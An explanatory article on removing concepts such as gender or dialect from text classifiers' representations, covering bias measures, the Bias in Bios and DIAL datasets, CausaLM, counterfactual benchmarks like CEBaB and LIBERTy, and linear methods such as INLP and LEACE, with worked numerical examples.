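# Removing a Concept from a Text Classifier's Representations: Does It Reduce Biased Predictions?

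## What it means to remove a concept, and how biased predictions are measured

Concept erasure changes a language model's internal representation of a text so that one chosen property, such as the text's topic or the gender of the person it describes, can no longer be recovered from the representation. Much of the interest in erasure comes from worries about text classifiers, which are programs that sort documents into categories. A classifier learns from past examples, and if gender or race was correlated with the category in those examples, the classifier may come to rely on it. Researchers hope to prevent this by erasing gender or race from the representation.

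De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, trained several classifiers on a large collection of online biographies to predict each person's profession after the sentence stating it had been removed. The simplest classifier, which used only the list of words occurring in the text, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons in the test data but only 54.5% of the female ones. As a result, women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but 11.6% of those it correctly identified. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, imagine a hospital that runs such a classifier on social-media profiles to decide who sees an advertisement for a surgeon's job, so that qualified women would see it less often than qualified men.

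Deleting the words that reveal gender reduces bias but does not eliminate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from biographies. Accuracy stayed roughly the same and the differences between men and women shrank, but for some professions they remained very large. New classifiers could also still predict gender from the stripped biographies with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, on a subsample with equal numbers of men and women in every profession, where random guessing would be 50% accurate. They used words like "husband" and "mother" in place of "she". So many ordinary words correlate with gender that deleting them all is not feasible, which is the reason to work on the representation instead of the text.

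### Encoder, representation, classifier, probe

A modern text classifier has two parts. The encoder, usually a language model such as Google's BERT, turns a text x into a vector h(x), a list of typically several hundred numbers or more. This vector is the representation. The classifier proper, c, is often a single linear layer, and it computes the prediction ŷ from the vector alone:

ŷ = c(h(x))

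The classifier's prediction depends on the text only through the vector h(x). If h(x) contains nothing predictive of gender, the prediction cannot depend on gender.

A text encoder's vectors can come to represent gender as a by-product of learning something else. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) showed this with DeepMoji, an encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on its vectors. A probe is a small separate classifier that receives only the vectors and learns to predict a protected attribute, meaning a property such as race or gender that, for legal or ethical reasons, should not affect a decision. The probes predicted the author's race with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age group with 67.1%.

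Erasure changes the representation either between the encoder and the last layer or inside the encoder. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) leaves the encoder as it is, applies a function g to its output, and retrains the last layer on the altered vectors, so that the prediction becomes c(g(h(x))). *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes the ideal as removing the sensitive attribute and nothing else. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) was developed to explain a classifier's predictions, and it presents the altered representation as a by-product that might reduce bias.

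"Bias" can refer to the gender information in a text's representation, to unequal performance for men and women, or to a prediction that changes when "she" becomes "he". A method can change one of these without changing the others. The invented counts below are enough to compute all three. A classifier sorts 200 biographies into surgeons and nurses, then sorts them again with the gender words swapped. A probe guesses each person's gender from the representation of the original text.

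| Biographies | Number | Predicted "surgeon" | Predicted "surgeon" after the swap | Probe right about gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeons | 20 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Male surgeons | 80 | 56 | 52 | 64 |
| Female nurses | 80 | 4 | 6 | 64 |
| Male nurses | 20 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

The classifier gets 161 of the 200 professions right, an accuracy of 80.5%.

### Leakage

Leakage is the accuracy with which a probe p recovers the concept z from the representation:

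leakage = P( p(h(x)) = z )

In the table, the probe is right 152 times out of 200, so leakage is 76%. The benchmark is 50%, the accuracy of always guessing the same gender, because half of the biographies are of women. Elazar and Goldberg say that an attribute has leaked if a probe can predict it better than chance, and that it is guarded if no probe can.

The probe's 76% accuracy might come entirely from detecting the profession, which the representation is supposed to contain. Someone who knew only the professions, and guessed "man" for every surgeon and "woman" for every nurse, would be right 160 times, or 80%. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of image data, He, Li and colleagues (2026) call this kind of guessing imputation. They distinguish it from conditional leakage, the information about the concept that remains among cases with the same label.

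Checking for conditional leakage means looking at the surgeons alone, where the probe correctly classifies 60% of the women and 80% of the men, an average of 70%. A probe with no information beyond the profession would label the same share of female and male surgeons as women, so its two success rates would average 50%. The representation therefore leaks gender within the profession, even though its overall leakage is lower than the leakage from profession alone. He et al. found the same pattern in chest X-rays, where the label was a diagnosis and the concept was whether the patient had a chest tube. After a standard erasure, a probe on the whole population did worse than guessing from the diagnosis, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

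Elazar and Goldberg avoid the confusion by giving the probe balanced data, in which every combination of label and attribute is equally common, so knowing the label does not help predict the attribute. Another weakness is that measured leakage depends on the probe. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) use the same probe design for every method they compare and treat the result as a lower bound on leakage, since a better probe might find more.

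### Gaps between groups

The true positive rate (TPR) of a profession is the share of its real members that the classifier recognizes. The TPR gap is the difference in that share between two groups:

TPR gap(y) = P( ŷ = y | woman, true profession y ) − P( ŷ = y | man, true profession y )

For surgeons in the table this is 11/20 − 56/80, or 55% − 70%, a gap of −15 percentage points. Equal opportunity is the condition that the gap is zero. (Some papers drop the sign and report the absolute value.)

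Demographic parity ignores the true profession and asks only whether each group receives a prediction equally often:

parity gap(y) = P( ŷ = y | woman ) − P( ŷ = y | man )

The classifier labels 15 of the 100 women and 58 of the 100 men "surgeon", so the parity gap is −43 points. A perfect classifier would have a larger gap, −60 points, because 20 of the women and 80 of the men in the data are surgeons. Whether a large parity gap is a fault therefore depends on whether one thinks the predictions should reflect that difference. Equal opportunity avoids this problem because a perfect classifier always satisfies it. Most of the research on biographies uses the TPR gap, which measures departures from equal opportunity.

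With 28 professions there are 28 TPR gaps, some favouring women and some men. A plain average would let them cancel. The usual summary is the root mean square over the K professions:

RMS gap = √( (1/K) · Σ TPR gap(y)² )

In the table, the gap for nurses is 76/80 − 18/20, or +5 points. The plain average of −15 and +5 is −5, while the root mean square (RMS) is √((225 + 25)/2), about 11.2. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, and every profession counts equally regardless of size, so a few small professions with large gaps can dominate the RMS. The choice of summary can change whether a method appears to reduce bias. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1 had an overall TPR gap of 6.05 on biographies and an RMS gap of 28.50. DDP, a debiasing method in that comparison, lowered the overall gap to 5.72 but raised the RMS gap to 30.41.

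Parity also has a many-class version, which is half the sum of the absolute parity gaps over all professions. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) applies it to 16 open language models that received a biography and a list of occupations. SmolLM2-1.7B had a smaller gap than Qwen2.5-0.5B (13.3% against 28.3%), but it also named the right occupation less often (28.7% of the time against 47.1%).

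No gap measure should therefore be used alone. In the invented example, if the classifier recognized 44 of the 80 male surgeons instead of 56, the TPR gap for surgeons would be zero, but only because it missed twelve more men, not because it recognized more women. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues propose a "do no harm" test, which requires that the group that was worse off before the intervention not have a lower TPR after it.

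### The counterfactual effect

Neither gap reveals why the groups differ. Perhaps the classifier reacts to the word "she", or perhaps female and male surgeons write about different things. The counterfactual effect isolates the concept by comparing each text with a version of itself in which only the concept has changed:

effect(y) = P( ŷ = y | do(woman) ) − P( ŷ = y | do(man) )

The notation do(woman) means that the gender in every text is set to female. For the 100 surgeons in the table, the female versions are the women's originals and the men's swapped texts, and the classifier recognizes 11 + 52 = 63 of them. It recognizes 13 + 56 = 69 of the male versions. The effect is therefore −6 points, much smaller than the TPR gap of −15. When every text has male words, the classifier still recognizes only 65% of the female surgeons, compared with 70% of the male ones, so part of the gap must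 come from elsewhere in the text.

De-Arteaga and colleagues ran this kind of test by removing first names and swapping the other gender words. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the type of representation. They point out that the swap shows what the classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's words, not what it would predict if the person had been of the other gender, because that person's career and the way they describe it might have differed too.

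Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, measured TPR gaps and counterfactual effects on the same biographies. For nearly all professions, the counterfactual effect was closer to zero than the TPR gap, and for a few, including DJs and pastors, the two had opposite signs. A small experiment in the paper shows why the measures differ. They took a classifier that gives each word a weight and set the weights of all listed gender words to zero. The counterfactual effect vanished for every profession because the classifier now scored both versions of a text identically, but most of the TPR gaps remained.

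The same thing happened when they trained BERT on the biographies together with gender-swapped copies. The counterfactual effect fell to nearly zero in all professions, but the TPR gaps did not shrink significantly. So a near-zero counterfactual effect is weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds, at least when the counterfactual comes from a word list. Word swaps can also produce ungrammatical sentences, and they miss every cue not on the list.

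### The two standard datasets

Most experiments on erasure and fairness in text use one or both of two datasets. The first is Bias in Bios, which De-Arteaga and colleagues built by searching web pages crawled between 2014 and 2018 for lines of the form "[name] is a [job title]". They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which gave them 397,340 biographies in English. Each biography's opening sentence supplies the occupation label, and the classifier receives the rest. Professors account for 118,400 of the biographies and rappers for 1,406. Since a quarter of each occupation's biographies go into the test set, the TPR gap for rappers is computed from only about 350 biographies, yet it counts as much in the RMS gap as the gap for professors.

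Gender in this dataset is binary and comes from the pronouns in each biography. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification erases people who do not fit it. They also could not be sure that the subjects wrote their own biographies, and people with online biographies are not a representative sample of the workforce. The full dataset is no longer public, according to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which uses a version with about 98% of the data, so the missing data alone may explain small differences between papers.

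The other dataset, called Moji or DIAL, consists of tweets. The task is to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the protected attribute is race, with dialect standing in for it. Both labels were assigned automatically. For sentiment, Elazar and Goldberg labelled tweets using lists of happy and sad emojis, then deleted the emojis. The dialect labels are based on *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), which started from 59.2 million tweets with a known location. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor looked up the racial make-up of the census area each tweet came from, averaged it for each user, and fitted a statistical model that combined this with the words in the tweets. Elazar and Goldberg kept the tweets that the model assigned to African-American English or Standard American English with more than 80% confidence.

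Blodgett and colleagues call the neighbourhood figures a "rough proxy" for an author's demographics, and point out that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and not all its speakers are African-American. An experiment on these tweets is therefore about dialect rather than demographics. Dialect is also hard to erase here, because the labels depend partly on the words the encoder reads.

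The tweets are useful because researchers can set the strength of the bias. Shen and colleagues describe the usual training set as 40% happy tweets in African-American English, 10% happy tweets in Standard American English, 10% sad tweets in African-American English, and 40% sad tweets in Standard American English. Each sentiment and each dialect makes up half of the data, but dialect predicts sentiment 80% of the time. This is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but not where the classifier will be used. When Ravfogel and colleagues varied the strength of the correlation, the TPR gap between the dialects rose steadily from 0.19 with no correlation to 0.45 at the 80% level.

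Accuracy also rose in that experiment, from 76% to 84%, as expected if the test tweets have the same skew and dialect is a useful clue. Shen and colleagues test on balanced data, in which all four combinations are equally common. Dialect is then a misleading clue, so a classifier that stops using it may become more accurate. Such a difference between training and test data is called distribution shift, and any measure of the accuracy lost to erasure depends on whether the test has one. The proportions also vary between papers that use the same name for the data. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), 36.93% of the DIAL sentiment tweets are in African-American English, rather than half.

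One reason to expect leakage and the gaps to fall together is Elazar and Goldberg's proof that, on fully balanced data, a classifier with a guarded representation satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity. But real data are rarely balanced, erasure is rarely complete, and Shen and colleagues found that leakage and TPR gaps do not always fall together. Experiments as well as theory are therefore needed to determine whether a method that lowers leakage also reduces the gaps between groups and the counterfactual effect, and how much accuracy the classifier loses.

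## CausaLM: training a language model to forget a concept

CausaLM began as a way to estimate the counterfactual effect of a concept on a classifier's predictions without rewriting any texts. Feder and colleagues considered rewriting impractical for most concepts. A simple program can swap "she" for "he", but changing the topic of a review means writing a new review, which the text generators of the time could not do reliably. CausaLM instead trains a second copy of the language model to produce a representation of the original text that leaves out the concept.

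### Treated and control concepts

Suppose a classifier labels political news articles as positive or negative, and its owner suspects that adjectives drive the predictions. Comparing articles with many positive adjectives to articles with few can't confirm this, because journalists may use harsher adjectives for some politicians than for others, and a difference in predictions could come from the politicians' names. In causal inference, the politician is called a confounder, a factor that influences both the adjectives and the rest of the text.

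Feder and colleagues ask users to write down such assumptions as a causal graph. Arrows run from the concepts to the text, from the text to its representation, and from the representation to the prediction. A dashed line between two concepts marks a possible common cause. The user then picks a treated concept, whose effect they want to measure, and a control concept, which the representation must keep. In the news example, adjectives are the treated concept and the politician is the control concept. Without the control, a language model that learned to ignore adjectives might also lose information about the politicians, and the measured effect of adjectives would then include the effect of the politicians.

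The experiments cover four treated concepts:

| Treated concept | What the model must become unable to predict | Control concept | Texts and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Whether a hidden word is an adjective | Other parts of speech | Reviews, sentiment |
| Topic | Whether the topic is unusually prominent in the text | A related topic | Reviews, sentiment |
| Gender | The gender of the person in the text | Race | Template sentences, mood |
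| Race | The race of the person in the text | Gender | Template sentences, mood |

### The extra training stage

A language model such as BERT first learns from a large amount of unlabelled text. It may then learn from more text that is closer to the task. Finally, a classifier on top of the model learns the task from labelled examples. CausaLM trains the model to forget a concept during the optional middle stage.

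During this stage, four small output layers read the representation. Two of them continue BERT's original exercises, which are to guess hidden words and to guess whether one sentence followed another. The other two predict the control concept and the treated concept. The encoder learns to minimise this loss:

L = L_words + L_sentences + L_control − λ · L_treated

Each L on the right is the average error of one output layer. The minus sign makes the encoder's loss fall when predictions of the treated concept get worse. The weight of that term is λ, which Feder and colleagues set to 1 throughout.

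Minimising this formula over all parameters at once would not work, because the layer that predicts gender would also learn to predict badly. It could do so without any change in the representation, for instance by giving the opposite of the right answer. Gradient reversal, borrowed from research on adapting classifiers to new kinds of data, prevents this. Training computes a gradient for each parameter, working backwards from the network's output. The gradient measures how the error would change if the parameter changed, and training adjusts the parameter to reduce the error. The layer that predicts gender receives its ordinary gradient, so it keeps getting better at predicting gender. A step between this layer and the encoder leaves the representation unchanged on the way forward but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The reversed gradient therefore changes the encoder in the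 direction that makes gender harder to predict. If training goes as intended, even a well-trained layer cannot predict gender from the final representation.

Others had used gradient reversal during task training, where it can work against the main objective. Feder and colleagues argue that CausaLM largely avoids this conflict because the adversarial training ends before the task training begins. But later training that changes the encoder could bring the concept back.

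CausaLM checked the finished encoder by training probes on its representations. Probe accuracy was only slightly above chance for gender and adjectives, and it dropped less for race and topics. Accuracy on the control concepts fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. The paper describes the probing as a sanity check, since low accuracy does not prove that the information is gone.

### What TReATE compares

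There are now two encoders, the original BERT and the one that has lost the treated concept. Feder and colleagues train a classifier for the same task on each of them and give both classifiers the same texts. Their estimate of the concept's effect is the average difference between the two outputs. They call it the textual representation-based average treatment effect, or TReATE:

TReATE = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σ_y | P(y | xᵢ) − P′(y | xᵢ) |

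Here n is the number of test texts, P(y | xᵢ) is the probability that the original classifier assigns to class y for text xᵢ, and P′ is the corresponding probability from the classifier that uses the new encoder. For a text with three possible classes, if one classifier assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other assigns 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the difference is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. Possible values range from 0 to 2.

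Where every text xᵢ has a counterfactual version x̃ᵢ, one can compute the true effect with a single classifier:

true effect = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σ_y | P(y | xᵢ) − P(y | x̃ᵢ) |

The true effect compares two texts in one classifier, while TReATE compares one text in two classifiers. Two separately trained classifiers will disagree somewhat even if the concept plays no role. This disagreement raises TReATE because the formula adds up absolute differences, which cannot cancel. One could estimate the increase by comparing the original BERT with a BERT that had the same extra training without the adversarial term. Feder and colleagues define this comparison, but their tables of effects do not include it.

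### Estimates on sentences with swapped names

The test data for gender and race are artificial. The Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEEC) has 33,738 sentences that Feder and colleagues generated from 42 templates, and the task is to recognise each sentence's mood. A typical sentence is "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym". Its gender counterfactual changes "Sara" to "Dan" and "she" to "he", and its race counterfactual changes "Sara" to "Nia", a name from a list of common African-American names. Feder and colleagues added ambiguous emotion words to keep classifiers from just memorising which words go with which mood. They also added filler sentences, some of which appear more often with one mood than with the others.

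The data comes in three versions. In the balanced version, gender and race have almost no correlation with mood. The other two have a planted correlation of about 0.07 (weak) and 0.24 (strong). The table gives the true effects and the estimates from CausaLM and iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP, the method of *Null It Out*, repeatedly finds a direction that predicts the concept and deletes it. The last column is the sum of the absolute values of the original classifier's TPR gaps across moods.

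| Concept and planted correlation | True effect | CausaLM | INLP | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, none | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 0.003 |
| Gender, weak | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.331 | 0.014 |
| Gender, strong | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.003 |
| Race, none | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.002 |
| Race, weak | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.621 | 0.012 |
| Race, strong | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 | 0.049 |

CausaLM is never off by more than 0.039, and Feder and colleagues conclude that it estimates the effect successfully. That is fair for the large effects, but the relative error is considerable for small ones. In the balanced data, the gender estimate is 45% too high and the race estimate is more than three times the true effect. The confidence intervals of the estimate and the true effect don't overlap in either case. The race estimates also fall slightly from the balanced to the weakly biased data, while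 the true effect nearly doubles. Ordinary disagreement between two classifiers might produce an error of about 0.03. Someone using TReATE to check whether a classifier was free of racial bias would have trouble telling an effect of 0.014 from one of 0.04.

INLP does much worse, and Feder and colleagues suggest this is because it does not protect control concepts. But they also tested the two methods with different classifiers. For INLP, they used a logistic regression on only the single vector that BERT produces for its special classification token, while their own classifier also read the vectors for the individual words. This difference could account for a good part of INLP's error in the balanced data, where names were random and there should have been little confounding between race and gender to control for.

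The TPR gap was 0.003 on both the balanced data and the data with a strong planted gender bias, although the true effect of gender more than doubled between them, from 0.086 to 0.210. This is probably because the TPR gap counts only final decisions. If swapping a name lowers the probability of "joy" from 0.95 to 0.75, the counterfactual effect increases but the decision stays the same. The strongly biased test data also had the same gender correlation as the training data, so relying on gender would seldom have led to a wrong answer.

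CausaLM did about as well on adjectives, where the counterfactual was the same review with its adjectives deleted. In the balanced reviews, the true effect was 0.397 and CausaLM's estimate was 0.385. Comparing the average predictions for texts with and without the concept was much less accurate, giving an estimate of only 0.01. With a strong planted correlation, the true effect rose to 0.634 and CausaLM's estimate to 0.603.

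No counterfactual reviews existed for topics, so Feder and colleagues instead checked whether the estimates made sense across product types, and on the whole they did. For example, forgetting the topic most typical of book reviews changed predictions by 0.131 for books and 0.034 for electronics. Adding a second control topic to the experiment on films reduced the estimate from 0.207 to 0.190, which suggests that a single control had left some confounding.

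### Training on biased data, testing on balanced data

The evidence that CausaLM reduces bias comes from a separate experiment. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on the data with the strongest planted correlation and tested them on balanced data. They compared three encoders: the original BERT, a BERT that had extra training on the same texts but without the concept tasks, and the CausaLM encoder. These are the accuracies:

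| Concept | Correlation with label in training | Original BERT | Extra training only | CausaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.971 |
| Race | 0.242 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.970 |
| Topic | 0.127 | 0.584 | 0.564 | 0.742 |
| Adjectives | 0.76 | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.793 |

CausaLM was the most accurate in all four cases. The share of wrong predictions fell from 7.6% to 2.9% for gender and from 7.8% to 3.0% for race. Extra exposure to the texts alone slightly lowered accuracy, so it cannot explain the gain.

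A classifier that relies less on gender should be more accurate under this shift, but higher accuracy is only indirect evidence of reduced bias. Feder and colleagues do not report TPR gaps for the new classifiers, so the experiment does not show whether accuracy improved equally for women and men. Very high accuracy does limit the difference. If half the sentences are about women and 2.9% of all predictions are wrong, accuracy for women and accuracy for men can differ by at most 5.8 percentage points. For the original BERT, the limit would be 15.2 points. The gap for a single mood could still be larger than the overall gap. Accuracy sets no useful limit for topics and adjectives, where the new classifiers still got a fifth to a quarter of the reviews wrong.

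Feder and colleagues had a swapped version of every EEEC sentence, so they could have tested the new classifier more directly by running both versions through it and measuring how much its predictions still changed. They define a good counterfactual representation as one that leads to the same output for both versions, but they report the change in predictions only for the classifier on the original BERT. So the experiment doesn't show whether the counterfactual effect went to zero or only became small enough to stop causing errors.

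The gender and race results also come from an easy case. In EEEC, only a name and a few words such as "she" reveal the person's gender, and the names come from short lists. The training and test sentences use the same templates and lists, so the encoder was trained to ignore the same names that appear in the test. Online biographies are harder because ordinary words throughout them also reveal gender.

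The reviews are real text, but the result for topics is hard to interpret. The planted correlation was the weakest of the four, yet the original BERT's accuracy was only 58.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Feder and colleagues created the correlation by deleting reviews according to their topic, which must also have changed the mix of products in the training data and may partly explain the low accuracy. All the experiments used one random seed and untuned settings, so differences of a point or two mean little. The gains of 4.3 to 15.8 points are larger than that, but their stability is unknown without repeated runs.

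### Limits that the method's developers acknowledge

Feder and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends heavily on the causal graph. If the user omits a confounder, training may remove it from the encoder's representations along with the treated concept. The user can check that the chosen control concept is still predictable, but this check does not cover concepts that nobody thought of. Feder and colleagues argue that other explanation methods also rest on assumptions about how texts are generated, but leave them unstated.

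CausaLM also treats every concept as either present or absent. This works for adjectives, which one can delete from a review, but less well for gender, because English sentences about a person usually reveal it and the question of interest is what would happen if a woman were a man. TReATE instead compares a representation that encodes gender with one that does not. Feder and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but point out that the estimates were still close to the effect of swapping gender.

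A further difficulty arises when one concept causes another. CausaLM gives the example of a clinical note in which a patient's depression leads the doctor to recommend a treatment. An encoder cannot forget the depression and keep everything about the recommendation, because the recommendation reveals the depression. In some such cases the estimate mixes the direct effect of depression with its effect through the recommendation, and in others no meaningful estimate is possible. The same problem could arise in hiring. If gender influenced which jobs a person had held, an encoder that forgot gender completely would also have to forget part of the career history.

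### CEBaB: a test on human-written counterfactuals

Feder and colleagues called for a dataset with natural texts and accurate counterfactuals, because the EEEC sentences were artificial and deleting adjectives automatically can leave reviews ungrammatical. Two of them then helped build one, *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022). The team started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them so that each new version changed the opinion on one aspect and kept everything else the same. The aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise, and the opinion on each can be positive, negative or absent. Five people then checked each aspect label and rated each text from one to five stars. The dataset contains 15,089 texts.

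Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict the star rating and recorded how its output changed between two versions of a review. They then used several explanation methods to predict that change. They measured each method's error as the average distance between the actual and predicted changes, using three distance measures. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two changes, the norm difference compares only their sizes, and L2 distance reflects both.

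| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Similar real review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The "similar real review" baseline is deliberately simple. To predict how the classifier's output would change if the food in a review became bad, it finds another review with bad food and the same opinions on the other aspects, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two. CausaLM did worse than this baseline on all three measures. Its estimates gave some information about the direction of the effects, but were no better than random guesses at their size. INLP, which had done so poorly on the template sentences, beat CausaLM on two of the three measures.

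The comparison put CausaLM at a disadvantage in some respects. CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, but about two in five of the edit pairs in CEBaB switch an opinion between positive and negative. The baseline also had information that CausaLM lacked about the intended change and the other aspects. Abraham and colleagues changed the original settings, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1, and trained on only 1,755 reviews. None of this explains why INLP did better, because INLP can also only remove a concept and had no more information than CausaLM.

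Abraham and colleagues suggest that a close connection to the original model helps. INLP edits the vectors of the classifier it is meant to explain, while CausaLM trains a new encoder, whose predictions may differ for reasons unrelated to the concept. The same weakness appeared in the small race effects. It counts against CausaLM more as an explanation method than as a way of reducing bias, because someone who only wants a fairer classifier doesn't need it to resemble the old one. But it also weakens the claim that the encoder forgets the treated concept and otherwise stays the same, which was part of the reason to expect fairer predictions with little loss in performance.

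### Changing a concept's value instead of deleting it

Later work has mostly tried to predict what happens when a concept takes a different value. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) trains a second model to imitate the classifier on both ordinary and counterfactual texts. In one version, the second model receives the original review plus a marker for an instruction such as "make the service bad", and learns to give the classifier's output for the review rewritten that way. In another version, it keeps each concept in a designated part of its internal state, and copying in that part from its state for any other review with the desired value changes the concept.

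Both versions achieved the best results on CEBaB at the time, whether the training pairs came from people rewriting reviews or from matching existing reviews with the right combination of opinions. However, the method needs such pairs, and CausaLM was designed to work without them. Wu and colleagues also found that the second model predicts about as accurately as the original and could replace it. But they wanted to make the classifier easier to explain, and a classifier that is easier to explain may be just as biased.

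Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, need neither counterfactual texts nor a new encoder. They split the vector of a text into two parts. The part x∥ contains everything that a linear probe could use to predict the concept, and x⊥ contains the rest. To give the text the concept value z, they keep x⊥ and replace x∥ with a typical value for texts that have z:

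new x∥ = W(z) · x⊥ + b(z)

The matrix W(z) and the vector b(z) come from an ordinary linear regression on the training texts with value z. The new vector therefore resembles the vector of a real text about, for example, a man with an otherwise identical biography, at least in its linear relationships. Unlike CausaLM, this method is not limited to concepts that are either present or absent.

They tested the method on EEEC+, a new set of 40,000 template texts with three racial groups instead of two. Their effect sizes are on half the scale of CausaLM's. With a planted correlation, the estimates were reasonable, at 0.280 for gender (true effect 0.225) and 0.211 for race (true effect 0.192). In balanced data they were far too low, at 0.013 for gender (true effect 0.159) and 0.020 for race (true effect 0.161), whereas CausaLM's had been too high. The low estimates may arise because a real swap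 replaces one name with another, which also shifts the vector in many small ways that a linear probe would not link to gender. If so, part of the "true" effect in EEEC+ comes from the individual names, and a method that changes only gender should not reproduce it.

On CEBaB, Lemberger and Saillenfest got lower errors than the similar-review baseline for L2 distance (0.71 against 0.81) and norm difference (0.41 against 0.49), but a slightly higher error for cosine distance (0.87 against 0.83). They used a linear classifier on a frozen BERT, so these numbers are not directly comparable with CausaLM's. The average effects were less accurate than one might expect from these errors. Changing the service from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.36 stars with the human-written texts and by 2.02 stars with the computed vectors.

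They then used the method to find which mistakes depend on gender in the Bias in Bios dataset. Of the male interior designers whom the classifier would have labelled correctly with the gender part of the vector set to female, it had originally labelled 38.5% as architects. Of the female surgeons whom it would have labelled correctly with the gender part set to male, it had originally labelled 10.8% as physicians. The method recovered eight of the ten pairs of professions that De-Arteaga and colleagues had found by swapping words, and it can locate bias without a list of gendered words. Lemberger and Saillenfest also report that adding the computed vectors to an unbalanced training set reduces bias. The classifier then learns from examples of both genders in each profession, so gender stays in the representation but becomes less useful for predicting profession.

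The newest benchmark, *LIBERTy*, covers decisions about people instead of restaurant reviews. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) criticise CEBaB for its short texts and for covering only four concepts, and argue that a human rewrite only approximates the text that would have existed if the facts had been different. They first define a causal model, for instance of how a candidate's characteristics influence one another and the content of a CV. A language model then writes the text from the resulting values. To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, update everything that depends on it, and have the language model write the text again with all the random inputs held fixed. This handles the case that was difficult for CausaLM, in which one concept causes another, because the benchmark specifies what should change and what should not.

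The three datasets cover CV screening, disease detection and workplace violence prediction. Toker and colleagues compared several families of explanation methods, including linear erasure. The best were matching methods, which use the representations of a model fine-tuned on the dataset to find similar real texts, much like the simple baseline in CEBaB. Even these left a lot of room for improvement.

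Toker and colleagues also measured how strongly the models respond when a concept such as race changes. Some large commercial models, including GPT-4o, responded very little to changes in demographic concepts, probably because their developers had trained them not to. Fine-tuned models could follow the effects built into the data, so a classifier trained on biased records can still be expected to learn the bias.

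## Other methods of erasing a concept

CausaLM requires further training of the language model, which is slow, and impossible for anyone who has only the model's output vectors. Post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged. They use a sample of output vectors, each with a concept label, to compute the function g that alters every vector before it reaches the classifier.

A small invented example illustrates most of these methods. Suppose an encoder turns each biography into two numbers. Two women have the vectors (−1, 1) and (1, 3), and two men have the vectors (−3, −5) and (3, 1). The second number is the first plus 2 for both women and the first minus 2 for both men.

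### Iterative nullspace projection

A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "woman" if the total is high enough. The weights form a vector w, which one can picture as a direction, and the score w·x depends only on how far x lies along it. The following step deletes that part of x:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) · w

Afterwards w·x′ is zero for every text, so the probe can no longer separate the texts. The part of each vector perpendicular to w stays the same. The vectors with a score of zero make up the probe's nullspace, and the step projects each text's vector onto it.

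One projection is usually not enough, because several directions can each contain some information about the concept. In the example, the direction that separates women from men by the widest margin is w = (−1, 1). The score along w is the second number minus the first, which is 2 for both women and −2 for both men. The projection moves the women to (0, 0) and (2, 2) and the men to (−4, −4) and (2, 2). The old probe can no longer tell the women from the men, but a new one that predicts "man" for numbers below −2 gets three of the four people right.

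INLP, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, therefore trains a new probe on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats. The final function applies all the projections in turn:

g(x) = Pₘ · … · P₂ · P₁ · x

For a concept with two values, each round of INLP deletes one dimension. In the example, a second round would leave nothing. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, but INLP can delete many of them. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to erase each word's part of speech, a concept with 18 values. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, and a probe still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

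### Equal means

Belrose and colleagues also proved exactly when linear guardedness holds. The condition is that every group has the same average vector. For gender, these three statements are equivalent:

1. No linear probe predicts z better than a constant guess.
2. E[x | woman] = E[x | man]
3. Cov(x, z) = 0

E[x | woman] is the average of the women's vectors, and Cov(x, z) contains the covariance of each number in the vector with the gender label z. The last two statements are equivalent because each covariance equals the difference between the women's and men's averages of that number, multiplied by the share of women and the share of men.

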